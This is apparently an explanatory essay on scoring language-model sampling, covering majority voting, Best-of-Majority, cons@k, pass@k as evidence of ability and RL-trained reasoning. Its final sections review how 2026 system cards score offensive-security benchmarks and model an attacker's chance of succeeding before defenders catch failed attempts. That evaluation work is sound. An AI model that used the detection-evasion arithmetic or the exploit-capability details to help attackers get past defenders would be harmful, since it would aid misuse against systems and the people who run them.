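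More varied attempts can also widen the gap. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, added different problem-solving instructions to the prompt for each attempt. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, this raised GPT-4o mini's pass@100 from 82% to 90%. They also found, in theory and in experiments, that the benefit can vanish with majority voting. A single new correct answer is enough to raise coverage, but the vote improves only if the new prompts change which answer is most common.

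### Changing the vote with new evidence

Ma and Zhang tested whether further evidence could correct wrong votes. They collected eight more answers to each question and replaced the original vote if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer.

When the eight answers came from the same model reasoning in the same way, requiring five of them to agree raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, and requiring seven never changed a vote. The convergence argument predicts this, since the new answers have the same distribution as the old ones.

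Results were better when the model wrote eight Python programs to compute the answer and the researchers ran them. Requiring six matching outputs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases without making any right ones wrong. The model presumably makes different errors when writing a program than when reasoning, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause of the improvement.

The largest gains came from asking a stronger model. Qwen3-30B's answers raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 14 points when five of the eight answers had to agree. But a vote among Qwen3-30B's eight answers alone was at least as accurate, so the smaller model's 16 attempts added computation without measurable benefit.

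### Why more votes can lower accuracy

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to check 500 factual claims by choosing one of four verdicts. As the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. On one claim, the model chose the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a vote over many answers nearly always gave the wrong verdict.

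Their explanation is that benchmarks mix easy problems, where the correct answer is the most common one, with hard problems, where it isn't. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, and a model has a success rate of 0.85 on the 60% of problems that are easy and 0.4 on the 40% that are hard.

| Votes | Easy problems | Hard problems | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
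| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 69.7% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 61% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Accuracy peaks at five votes and ends up 7 points below that of a single attempt. To see why, consider adding two votes to an odd number, 2j − 1. They can change the result only if the earlier vote was decided by a single vote, and accuracy on a problem with success rate p changes by

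C(2j − 1, j) · (p(1 − p))^j · (2p − 1)

The change is positive on easy problems and negative on hard ones. Both changes shrink as j grows, but the gains shrink faster because p(1 − p) is 0.1275 on the easy problems and 0.24 on the hard ones, so close votes become rare sooner on the easy problems. The total gain is 2.8 times the total loss when the number of votes rises from one to three, 1.5 times when it rises from three to five, and 0.8 times when it rises from five to seven.

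(The theorem that Chen, Davis and colleagues print for such mixtures predicts a steady rise here, because its proof has an inequality the wrong way round. Their simulations show the rise and fall correctly.)

Hard benchmarks can contain many problems on which voting lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for two small models, voting backfired on 56.6% and 65.7% of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting could still have raised their overall scores, because a problem with a 10% success rate can lose at most 10 points, while one at 60% can gain 40. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes such a case, in which voting was neutral or harmful on hard questions but helped overall because easy ones dominated.

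One possible remedy is to use many votes only where they help. In the GPQA experiment, using the best number of votes for each problem would have beaten a single attempt by 14 to 17 points, though that figure is optimistic because the same data were used to choose the number and to score it. Rules based on how strongly the attempts agreed fell far short of that gain and finished within 0.2 points of always using 64 votes. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness, so a lopsided vote can still be wrong. For the weaker of the two models, higher agreement did not even go with higher accuracy.

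### Answers that can't be counted

Wang, Wei and colleagues limited self-consistency to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set. Two good essays almost never match word for word, and neither do two correct programs unless they are very short. When no two attempts match, each gets one vote and the choice is random. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) rules out voting on research reports and on questions that require several answers.

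Agents' actions can be harder to count than they look. An agent can propose several next actions on a web page, group the matching ones and carry out the most common. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested this on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate action per step to 15.1% with 20, probably because differently worded candidates with the same meaning split the vote. On another benchmark, WebArena-Lite, doubling the candidates from 10 to 20 made almost no difference.

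Most substitutes for majority voting replace exact matching with another test of agreement. For code, a system can run the candidate programs on the same inputs and group those with the same outputs. For free-form text, *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) puts all the responses into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. For long agent tasks, an aggregator can read several whole trajectories and write a new answer, which need not match any of the original answers.

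These methods cover far more tasks, but the convergence proof does not apply to them. A model that determines which responses agree acts as a kind of verifier, and its mistakes affect the result.

### Voting, verifiers and Best-of-Majority

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Best-of-n fails when the verifier overrates a wrong answer, even a rare one, so which method is better depends on the verifier. On the Countdown puzzle, Korman's trained verifier beat voting by more than 20 points.

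General-purpose verifiers have performed less well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares selection methods on the same 12 candidates per problem, all from Qwen3-235B. Voting beat a single-model verifier on five of seven benchmarks, tied on one and lost by 0.1 points on the other. A consensus of several different models beat both methods on all seven, outscoring voting by 0.5 to 20 points. The paper's explanation is that different models make different mistakes.

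Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, combine voting with a reward model in three steps:

1. Draw n attempts and count how often each final answer occurs.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the attempts is below a threshold α.
3. Submit the remaining answer with the highest reward score, averaged in their experiments over the attempts that gave it.

The threshold removes rare answers, on which the reward model is likely to be least reliable. Without it, each extra attempt adds a chance of drawing a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly. Di and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from best-of-n grows with ε·√n until it reaches a constant, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the AI model's own attempts. For Best-of-Majority with enough attempts, the bound on the worst-case loss doesn't grow with n. It is of order ε/√p, where p is the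 success rate, plus the reward model's error on the correct answer.

The proof sets α at three quarters of the correct answer's probability, which is 22.5% for both problems in the earlier example. On the first problem, only the correct answer remains, since the wrong ones have 10% each. On the second, the correct answer and the 45% wrong answer both remain, so Best-of-Majority succeeds if the reward model scores the correct one higher. Voting alone would almost certainly fail on this problem.

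In practice, nobody knows the correct answer's probability in advance, so users have to guess the threshold. The method was tested on MATH-500 with 500 attempts per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 83.6% |
| Majority voting | 86.4% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.3% | 86.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.5% | 86.8% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 1.5% | 87.4% |

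Best-of-Majority's best result is one percentage point above voting, or five problems out of 500, and it comes from the most favourable of five thresholds tried on the same problems. This is weak evidence of an advantage over voting on this benchmark. The improvement over best-of-n is more convincing, because all five thresholds beat it. On 30 harder contest problems, best-of-n tended to get worse as attempts increased to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority held roughly steady and beat both best-of-n and voting from 200 attempts on.

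The threshold also makes Best-of-Majority discard the rare correct answers that keep coverage rising at large n. With 500 attempts and α at 1.5%, for example, an answer has to appear at least eight times to be kept.

### What a cons@k score measures

A cons@k score measures the accuracy of a system that makes k attempts and returns the most common answer. The system doesn't need an oracle to identify a correct attempt, as pass@k does, so a user who can extract and compare answers can build it and expect the same accuracy on similar problems. A user who makes only one call should expect the pass@1 accuracy instead. Running the system costs about k times as much as a single attempt, but it need not take k times as long because the attempts can run in parallel.

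Estimating cons@k requires the count of each answer, while estimating pass@k requires only the number of passes and failures. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give the example of 20 recorded attempts with 8 correct. If all 12 wrong attempts gave the same answer, a vote among nine attempts drawn from the 20 would be right 20.5% of the time. If they gave 12 different answers, it would be right 97.8% of the time. Pass@9 is 99.9% in both cases. The unbiased estimate of cons@k is the average result of the vote over every possible group of k attempts, and Gui and colleagues provide an algorithm that computes it without listing the groups.

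The rule for extracting answers also affects the score. In one experiment, accepting only answers in a particular box format left 36.5% of a small Qwen model's responses to MATH-500 without a usable answer, and accuracy with nine votes fell from 54.9% to 37.4%. A score published without its extraction rule may be hard to reproduce.

The last votes often add little accuracy for their cost. On SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, going from 9 votes to 17 nearly doubled the cost and raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points across four model configurations. Spending the same money on a different model may raise accuracy more. On Ma and Zhang's contest questions, the DeepSeek model scored 69.6% with 16 votes, while Qwen3-30B scored 84.0% with eight.

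## Whether one success in many samples shows an ability

When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, people often conclude that it has the ability and only needs better training or prompting to use it reliably. In steps, the argument is:

1. A correct output appeared among the attempts.
2. It wasn't luck.
3. What made it likely was something the model had learned about problems of this kind.
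4. So the model has the ability, which only needs drawing out.

Even an output graded as correct can be wrong, because with enough attempts a model can match a mistake in the answer key. Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for one of their GSM8K problems was wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the key's wrong answer in some of its 10,000 attempts and got credit for the problem, while the stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct got no credit because it never gave that answer.

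### What guessing earns

The table shows the pass@k that random guessing would earn.

| Possible answers, all equally likely | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 256 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 values | 3.3% | 42% | 66% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Integers from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 23% | 63% |

The last row applies to AIME, an American school contest that researchers often use to test reasoning. All its answers are integers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed 1,024 random integers for each of the 30 problems would expect to include the correct answer for about 19 of them.

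Because models don't guess uniformly, they can score above these figures by favouring common answers, such as small whole numbers, or far below them by repeating the same wrong answer. Dragoi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Its pass@k reached 100% by 8,192 attempts, but random guessing would reach 99% after 136, so the perfect score is almost no evidence that the model understands probability.

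The most extreme case is Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards. Brown and colleagues found that it answered 0.27% of MATH problems correctly with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. With that many attempts, a problem has a 63% chance of counting as solved even if each attempt has only a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so a model could reach that rate by guessing plausible ones. The 57% is therefore poor evidence that Pythia-160M can do competition mathematics. Brown and colleagues did check some reasoning by hand, but it came from a much stronger model on easier problems.

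Luck is a much weaker explanation when the answer is long. A 50-token program with ten plausible tokens at each position has 10^50 possible versions. Even if a trillion of them worked, 10,000 random draws would almost certainly miss them all. Pythia-160M failed completely on competitive programming, as one would expect if guessing had produced much of its MATH score, though Brown and colleagues suggest another reason, that the Pythia models had seen little code in training. One correct formal proof or long program is therefore strong evidence against luck if the proof checker or tests are strict.

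For short answers, the number of successes is more informative than whether there was at least one. In 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem, random guessing would produce one success on average, but it would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing ten.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known use of this argument concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each final answer. The training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. It greatly improves pass@1, and many researchers believed that it taught models new ways to reason.

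Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning at large k. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME. They also tested two coding models and one that solves problems with images, removing the multiple-choice questions from the image problems. They ran the original and trained versions at a temperature of 0.6 with the same prompt, which contained no worked examples. They usually drew 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem.

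The trained versions scored higher at k = 1, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the originals caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME, one trained model led its original by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind as k grew.

Yue and colleagues also followed one run as training continued, using competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH:

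| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They conclude that the training sharpens what the original model can already do and adds no new reasoning ability. On this view, some of the original model's rare successes become common after training, and others disappear.

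Two further results support them. On two AIME problems, the original model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's responses. And a model trained on reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its original at every k, so pass@k at large k can rise when training brings in something from outside the model.

The evidence that the trained models lose their lead at large k is stronger than the evidence that the original models overtake them. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms at k = 256, three of the trained models scored slightly above the original model on the new Omni-MATH problems, and all six did on MATH-500. Most of these differences were under a point, whereas the trained models had led by at least 14 points at k = 1.

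Some of the AIME successes could be lucky guesses. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Guessing random integers 1,024 times per problem would also be expected to solve 19.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues asked the original model to answer each AIME problem without any reasoning and removed the 12 problems it occasionally got right that way. The curves for the other 18 looked similar. They then read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest remaining problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The original model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. On GSM8K, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25.

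These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, though six AIME problems is a very small sample. The coding results are harder to explain by luck. The original model solved 23 of about 50 coding problems, and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can also reach a right answer through something it has learned other than the ability being tested, such as a memory of the problem from its training data or a shortcut that happens to work. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such successes inflate the original models' scores. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model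 writes before it, are correct. The estimator is otherwise the same as for pass@k.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. By ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the original model's training data ended.

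The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, an easier contest, where the original model soon found correct solutions. There was no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because it has many physics questions and the training used only mathematics problems with integer answers.

People couldn't read so many solutions, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks. The more attempts there are, the more likely the judge is to approve a bad one, as with a faulty verifier in best-of-n. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times and reported results under lenient and strict rules. Repeated checks help, but less so if the judge keeps making the same mistake.

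They also give a reason why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same probability for incorrect reasoning. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so an attempt with correct reasoning beats the average by

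α − [cα + (1 − c)β] = (1 − c)(α − β)

on average. This is positive whenever α is larger than β, so training favours sound reasoning without ever checking it.

The proof is compatible with the view that training only sharpens existing ability. If c is zero, no attempt contains correct reasoning, so training has nothing to reinforce. The experiments don't settle the matter either, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Wen and colleagues do show that, on hard contest problems, ordinary pass@k can exaggerate how much of the trained model's reasoning the original model could already produce.

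### New abilities or sharper ones

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves at large k. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that found statistically significant gains for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on coding problems. They also cite ProRL, which trains models for much longer than usual. Its developers found new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. They suspect that earlier experiments used too narrow a range of problems and stopped too soon. More training alone can't explain the different results, because it lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' run.

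Wang, Li and colleagues suggest how sharpening could produce new abilities. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the rate per step to 70%, this rises to about 17% (0.7^5). The model has only improved at steps it could already do, but it can now solve problems it almost never solved before.

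They tested this in artificial systems of algebra that the models couldn't have seen, such as one based on knitting instructions. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight afterwards, with an average success rate of 60% on these.

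Whether these are new abilities depends partly on k. A problem with a success rate of 0.24% has a 73% chance of producing no successes in 128 attempts, so it would usually look impossible. With 1,000 attempts, it has a 91% chance of producing at least one, and the same training would look like sharpening. For longer problems, the distinction stops mattering in practice. If a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would solve the problem about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raised that rate to 90%, it would solve the problem 12% of the time. It seems unreasonable to say that the original model already had that ability.

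Agents may gain more from reinforcement learning because they can gather information in several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can use at most T rounds of interaction, such as searches. They give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. An agent must first search for the director and then for the nationality, so they argue that no number of attempts with a single search can make up for the missing step. (Guessing could, since a few dozen attempts would cover the most common nationalities.)

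A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 200 questions, made 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the number solved at least once rose from 77 to 81 after training. The model gained five questions and lost one. On 100 maths problems used as a control, it gained three and lost three.

A five-to-one split is weak evidence, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. Questions with two independent searches showed the same split, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the combined ten to two only about one time in 25. This suggests a real but small extension in one model.

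A model can also gain new abilities from a stronger one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at the limit of what a model can solve, has a teacher guide the model on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. As with learning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the new abilities come at least partly from the teacher, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues.

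### Large k as a forecast

Some researchers defend using a large k to forecast what training could achieve. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats pass@k as an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can reach, because such training can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats the original model's pass@k as hidden potential. Its training method mainly penalises wrong answers and gives larger rewards for rarer correct ones, to raise pass@1 without losing coverage.

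Ni and colleagues applied the forecast to diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. Writing from left to right gave higher pass@k. Within 1,024 attempts, 21.3% of HumanEval problems could be solved only by writing from left to right, and 0.6% only with flexible order. They then trained a model to write from left to right, and it compared well with models trained by more complicated methods that keep the flexible order. This modestly supports the forecast, since the training methods also differed in other ways.

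A forecast should use a k close to the number of attempts that the training will make at each problem. In Zhai and colleagues' training, the model made eight attempts at each question on each of ten passes, or 80 in total. A problem with a fixed success rate of one in 1,000 has only about an 8% chance of earning a reward in 80 attempts, so its contribution to pass@1,000 is a poor guide to what that training would reinforce.

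Even with a well-chosen k, pass@k gives a rough limit on a model's pass@1 after training but doesn't predict it. The models trained with the six algorithms Yue and colleagues tested had pass@1 scores more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. The limit can also be too low, because training on easier problems can enable a model to solve harder ones, as in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment.

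### Capping k

In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose keeping k between 2 and 32. They argue that larger values give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach the right answer and make it harder to tell models apart.

The cap works well for AIME, where 32 random guesses would score only 3%. But it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions. Le and colleagues also report pass@32 on GPQA Diamond, whose questions normally have four options. Random guessing would score over 99.9%, and none of their models reached 85%. Their method, which encourages more varied responses, raised one small model's score from 67% with ordinary training to 77%. The improvement could reflect better reasoning or just a wider spread of guesses.

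A cap can also hide real but rare successes. If a model writes a correct proof once in 500 attempts, pass@32 will usually miss it, though a proof checker would have ruled out luck. The right k depends on how guessable the answers are and on what the score is for. (For misuse, it depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.)

### What to report with the score

A pass@k score can support a claim about ability only if readers know k, the chance baseline and whether the reasoning was sound.

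A claim that a model can or can't solve a problem should state k, the number of attempts, because the claim depends on it. A model that fails 128 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 2%, which would almost certainly produce at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

The chance baseline should use the same k and the same kind of answer. A baseline from uniform guessing is easy to calculate but may be too low, since models' guesses often favor plausible answers. A better baseline is how often the model is right when it answers without reasoning. Yue and colleagues used this method to filter AIME problems.

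Checking the reasoning behind correct answers matters most on problems the model rarely solves, where one lucky attempt can decide the score. A report of this check should state how many problems it covered, who or what judged the solutions, and how many problems had at least one sound solution. A formal proof needs no separate check, because the proof checker has already examined every step.

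## Which score a claim about risk needs

Claims that an AI model could do harm in the wrong hands, that it couldn't, and that it will rarely misbehave once people are using it need different evidence. One success in many attempts can support the claim that a model could do harm. Repeated failures never prove that it couldn't, although they do limit how often it is likely to succeed. A deployed model runs so many times that misbehavior too rare to appear in testing may happen every day.

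### What a person could do with the model

Pass@k fairly indicates what someone could do with a model if they can make k attempts, can recognise a success, and lose little from each failure. If any of these conditions isn't met, the right figure is closer to pass@1.

When a failed attempt wastes only computing time and success is obvious, the success rate can be used to calculate the average cost of a success. If the success rate is p, a person who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average, so if an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs about $1,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes an estimate of this kind from Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the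 same price per token.

Success is easy to recognise in security tests that ask the model to retrieve a hidden secret, but harder to recognise in real software. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, and it had a working result after 29 hours. Experts then found that the original check had accepted an unfinished answer, because the test copy lacked some of the protections in the released version. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the released version.

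Recognition was also the main problem for GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar test. According to OpenAI, the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging its leads, including which deserved more work and which were harmless bugs. More attempts would have given it more leads to misjudge.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives an example from defenders. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners. Someone had to sort the real flaw from the false alarms. Epoch points out that this takes less work when the model can also build a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is real.

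### When failures can be caught

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders catch each failed attempt with probability d, which ends the whole effort. The person can try again only if an attempt fails unnoticed, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance S of succeeding before being caught therefore satisfies

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) · S

which gives

S = p / (p + d − pd)

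If p and d are both 0.1, S is 53%. Without monitoring, 100 attempts with the same p would almost certainly include at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | Pass@100 with no detection | Success before capture, 1% of failures caught | Success before capture, 10% of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 63% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9% | 1% |

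The last two columns allow unlimited attempts, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. With p and d both at 0.1, the chance of success is already 46% after ten attempts. Improving the model raises this chance much more than allowing extra attempts does. When p is much smaller than d, S is roughly p/d, so doubling p roughly doubles S.

OpenAI uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench, a test built on real flaws in web applications. It runs each challenge three times and averages the scores. One reason it gives is that consistency affects both the cost of finding flaws and the chance of being caught by defences designed to spot large numbers of attempts.

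The formula simplifies reality by assuming that defenders notice only failures and that their vigilance never changes. It also gives no credit for partial success, although many tasks allow someone to keep what has worked and retry only the rest.

### Retrying one step at a time

Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If it works through all five without checking, it succeeds 3% of the time. If it can check each step and try it up to five times before moving on, it succeeds 85% of the time.

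| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 85% |

Most of the improvement comes from checking each step, as with the theorems of a long proof. Five attempts at the whole task, checked only at the end, also allow up to 25 tries at individual steps, but they produce a success only 15% of the time.

Software is often close to the bottom row of the table. A program runs or crashes within seconds, and it is easy to try again. In a biology laboratory, checking a step requires an experiment that uses up materials and may take weeks, so someone may have only one or two tries at each step. A model with the same pass@1 per step in both fields can therefore be much more capable in practice in software than in biology. Comparing the fields by pass@k can be even more misleading, because pass@k assumes k attempts and an instant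 check, which may not be possible in a laboratory.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning to set a threshold for a biology test in which the model predicts which protein designs will bind to a target. Experiments are expensive and errors compound across steps, so one weak step can hold back a whole project. OpenAI therefore expected a real change in ability only at a fairly high success rate per step, and set the threshold at 30%, partly on the advice of outside experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. At 30% per step, a five-step project would succeed 0.2% of the time with one try at each step, 3% with two and 40% with five.

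A model that can troubleshoot helps a person understand why a step failed, which improves their chance on the next try. OpenAI tests troubleshooting with 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that aren't available online. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 48.0% correctly, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. The answers were written, so they are weaker evidence about what a novice could do in the lab.

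Success rates on separate steps can also overstate a model's ability to complete the whole task. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes a "composition gap" in the older GPT-5.2-Codex, which could do difficult individual security tasks but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in the CyScenarioBench test. Tests of isolated steps don't measure the separate skills of planning the steps and recovering from mistakes.

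### How the 2026 reports score security tests

Results on CyScenarioBench show why one score isn't enough. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%. Irregular doesn't state how many attempts the model made at each scenario, so the 7 of 11 is a best-case score with an unknown k.

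The four unsolved scenarios added nothing to the average. If every scenario got the same number of attempts, the model succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at the other seven, so it failed more often than not even on the scenarios that count as solved. Irregular concluded that the model was unreliable at carrying out many types of operation from start to finish.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 59% and succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on the same version of the test and succeeded at least once on 6 of 10. The best-case score rose by half, while the average more than doubled.

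On Irregular's set of 22 shorter challenges, the two scores even moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 at least once, while Astra solved only 20. But Astra's average success rate was higher in two of the three skill areas and about the same in the third. A reader who saw only the number solved would conclude that the newer model was weaker. (The number of attempts may also have differed.)

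OpenAI reports both kinds of score for SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the challenges within four attempts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model, gives its pass@1 as 55.9%. If all the challenges had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved 96% of them, so most of the model's failures were on challenges it fails nearly every time.

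The ExploitBench score in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report goes further than pass@k because it pools everything the model achieved in five runs. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and for each one it records which of 16 levels of control the model reached. If one run reached levels 1 to 6 on a flaw and another reached levels 1 to 4 plus 7 and 8, the score for that flaw was 8 out of 16, although each run reached only six levels. Pooling makes sense if a person could combine the results of several runs, but it overstates what any single run delivers.

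Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an average of 10.1 levels per run, or 63%, and a score of 70% when Anthropic pooled three runs. These figures come from a version of the test that prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. Anthropic also counted 99 complete successes in 410 runs, some with that prompting and some without.

| Test and model | Average of single attempts | Best-case or pooled score |
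|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 28% | 64% (7 of 11 scenarios) |
| CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra (September) | 59% | 90% (9 of 10 scenarios) |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% (4 attempts) |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% (4 attempts) |
| ExploitBench, Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 70% (3 attempts pooled) |

Pooled scores are easy to compare wrongly. The noze review lists ExploitBench scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for a Claude model. The 70% matches Anthropic's figure for Opus 5. But OpenAI pooled five runs and Anthropic three, and OpenAI had also started to give full marks for a flaw if any run achieved complete control. Astra is probably the stronger model on this test, though by less than 30 points under equal rules. OpenAI also suspects that Astra's memory of old vulnerabilities inflated its score.

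The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the number of successful attempts. In its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 8 of 10. Readers can calculate the uncertainty from these counts. The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 93% for 7 out of 10 and 44% to 97% for 8 out of 10, so the results don't show which model is better. Readers can also estimate how likely someone is to succeed at least once in several attempts. At a success rate of 70%, three attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time.

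Earlier reports relied more on large k. Epoch AI lists the scoring rules for about fifteen security benchmarks. Most use pass@1, but OpenAI used pass@12 for its hacking puzzles and pass@16 for its simulated networks, and Anthropic used pass@8 for a test on financial contracts written in code. For the puzzles, OpenAI made 16 runs and reported pass@12 over the "best set of rollouts". If that means the 12 most favourable runs, one success in 16 runs was enough to solve a puzzle, so the score was in effect pass@16. For a puzzle that the model solves in 5% of runs, that would raise the score from 46% to 56%.

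The choice of score matters less once a model almost always succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 challenges it was given from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, in each of ten trials, compared with the 30 trials per challenge given to earlier models. Pass@1, pass@10 and pass^10 were therefore all 100%. OpenAI has since retired its own puzzles and CVE-Bench because its models score too close to the maximum on both.

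### Do best-case scores exaggerate the threat?

Critics of best-case scores argue that real attackers have fewer attempts, less reliable ways to check whether an attempt worked, and more to lose than the scores imply. The test environments support this argument. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so d is zero in the formula above.

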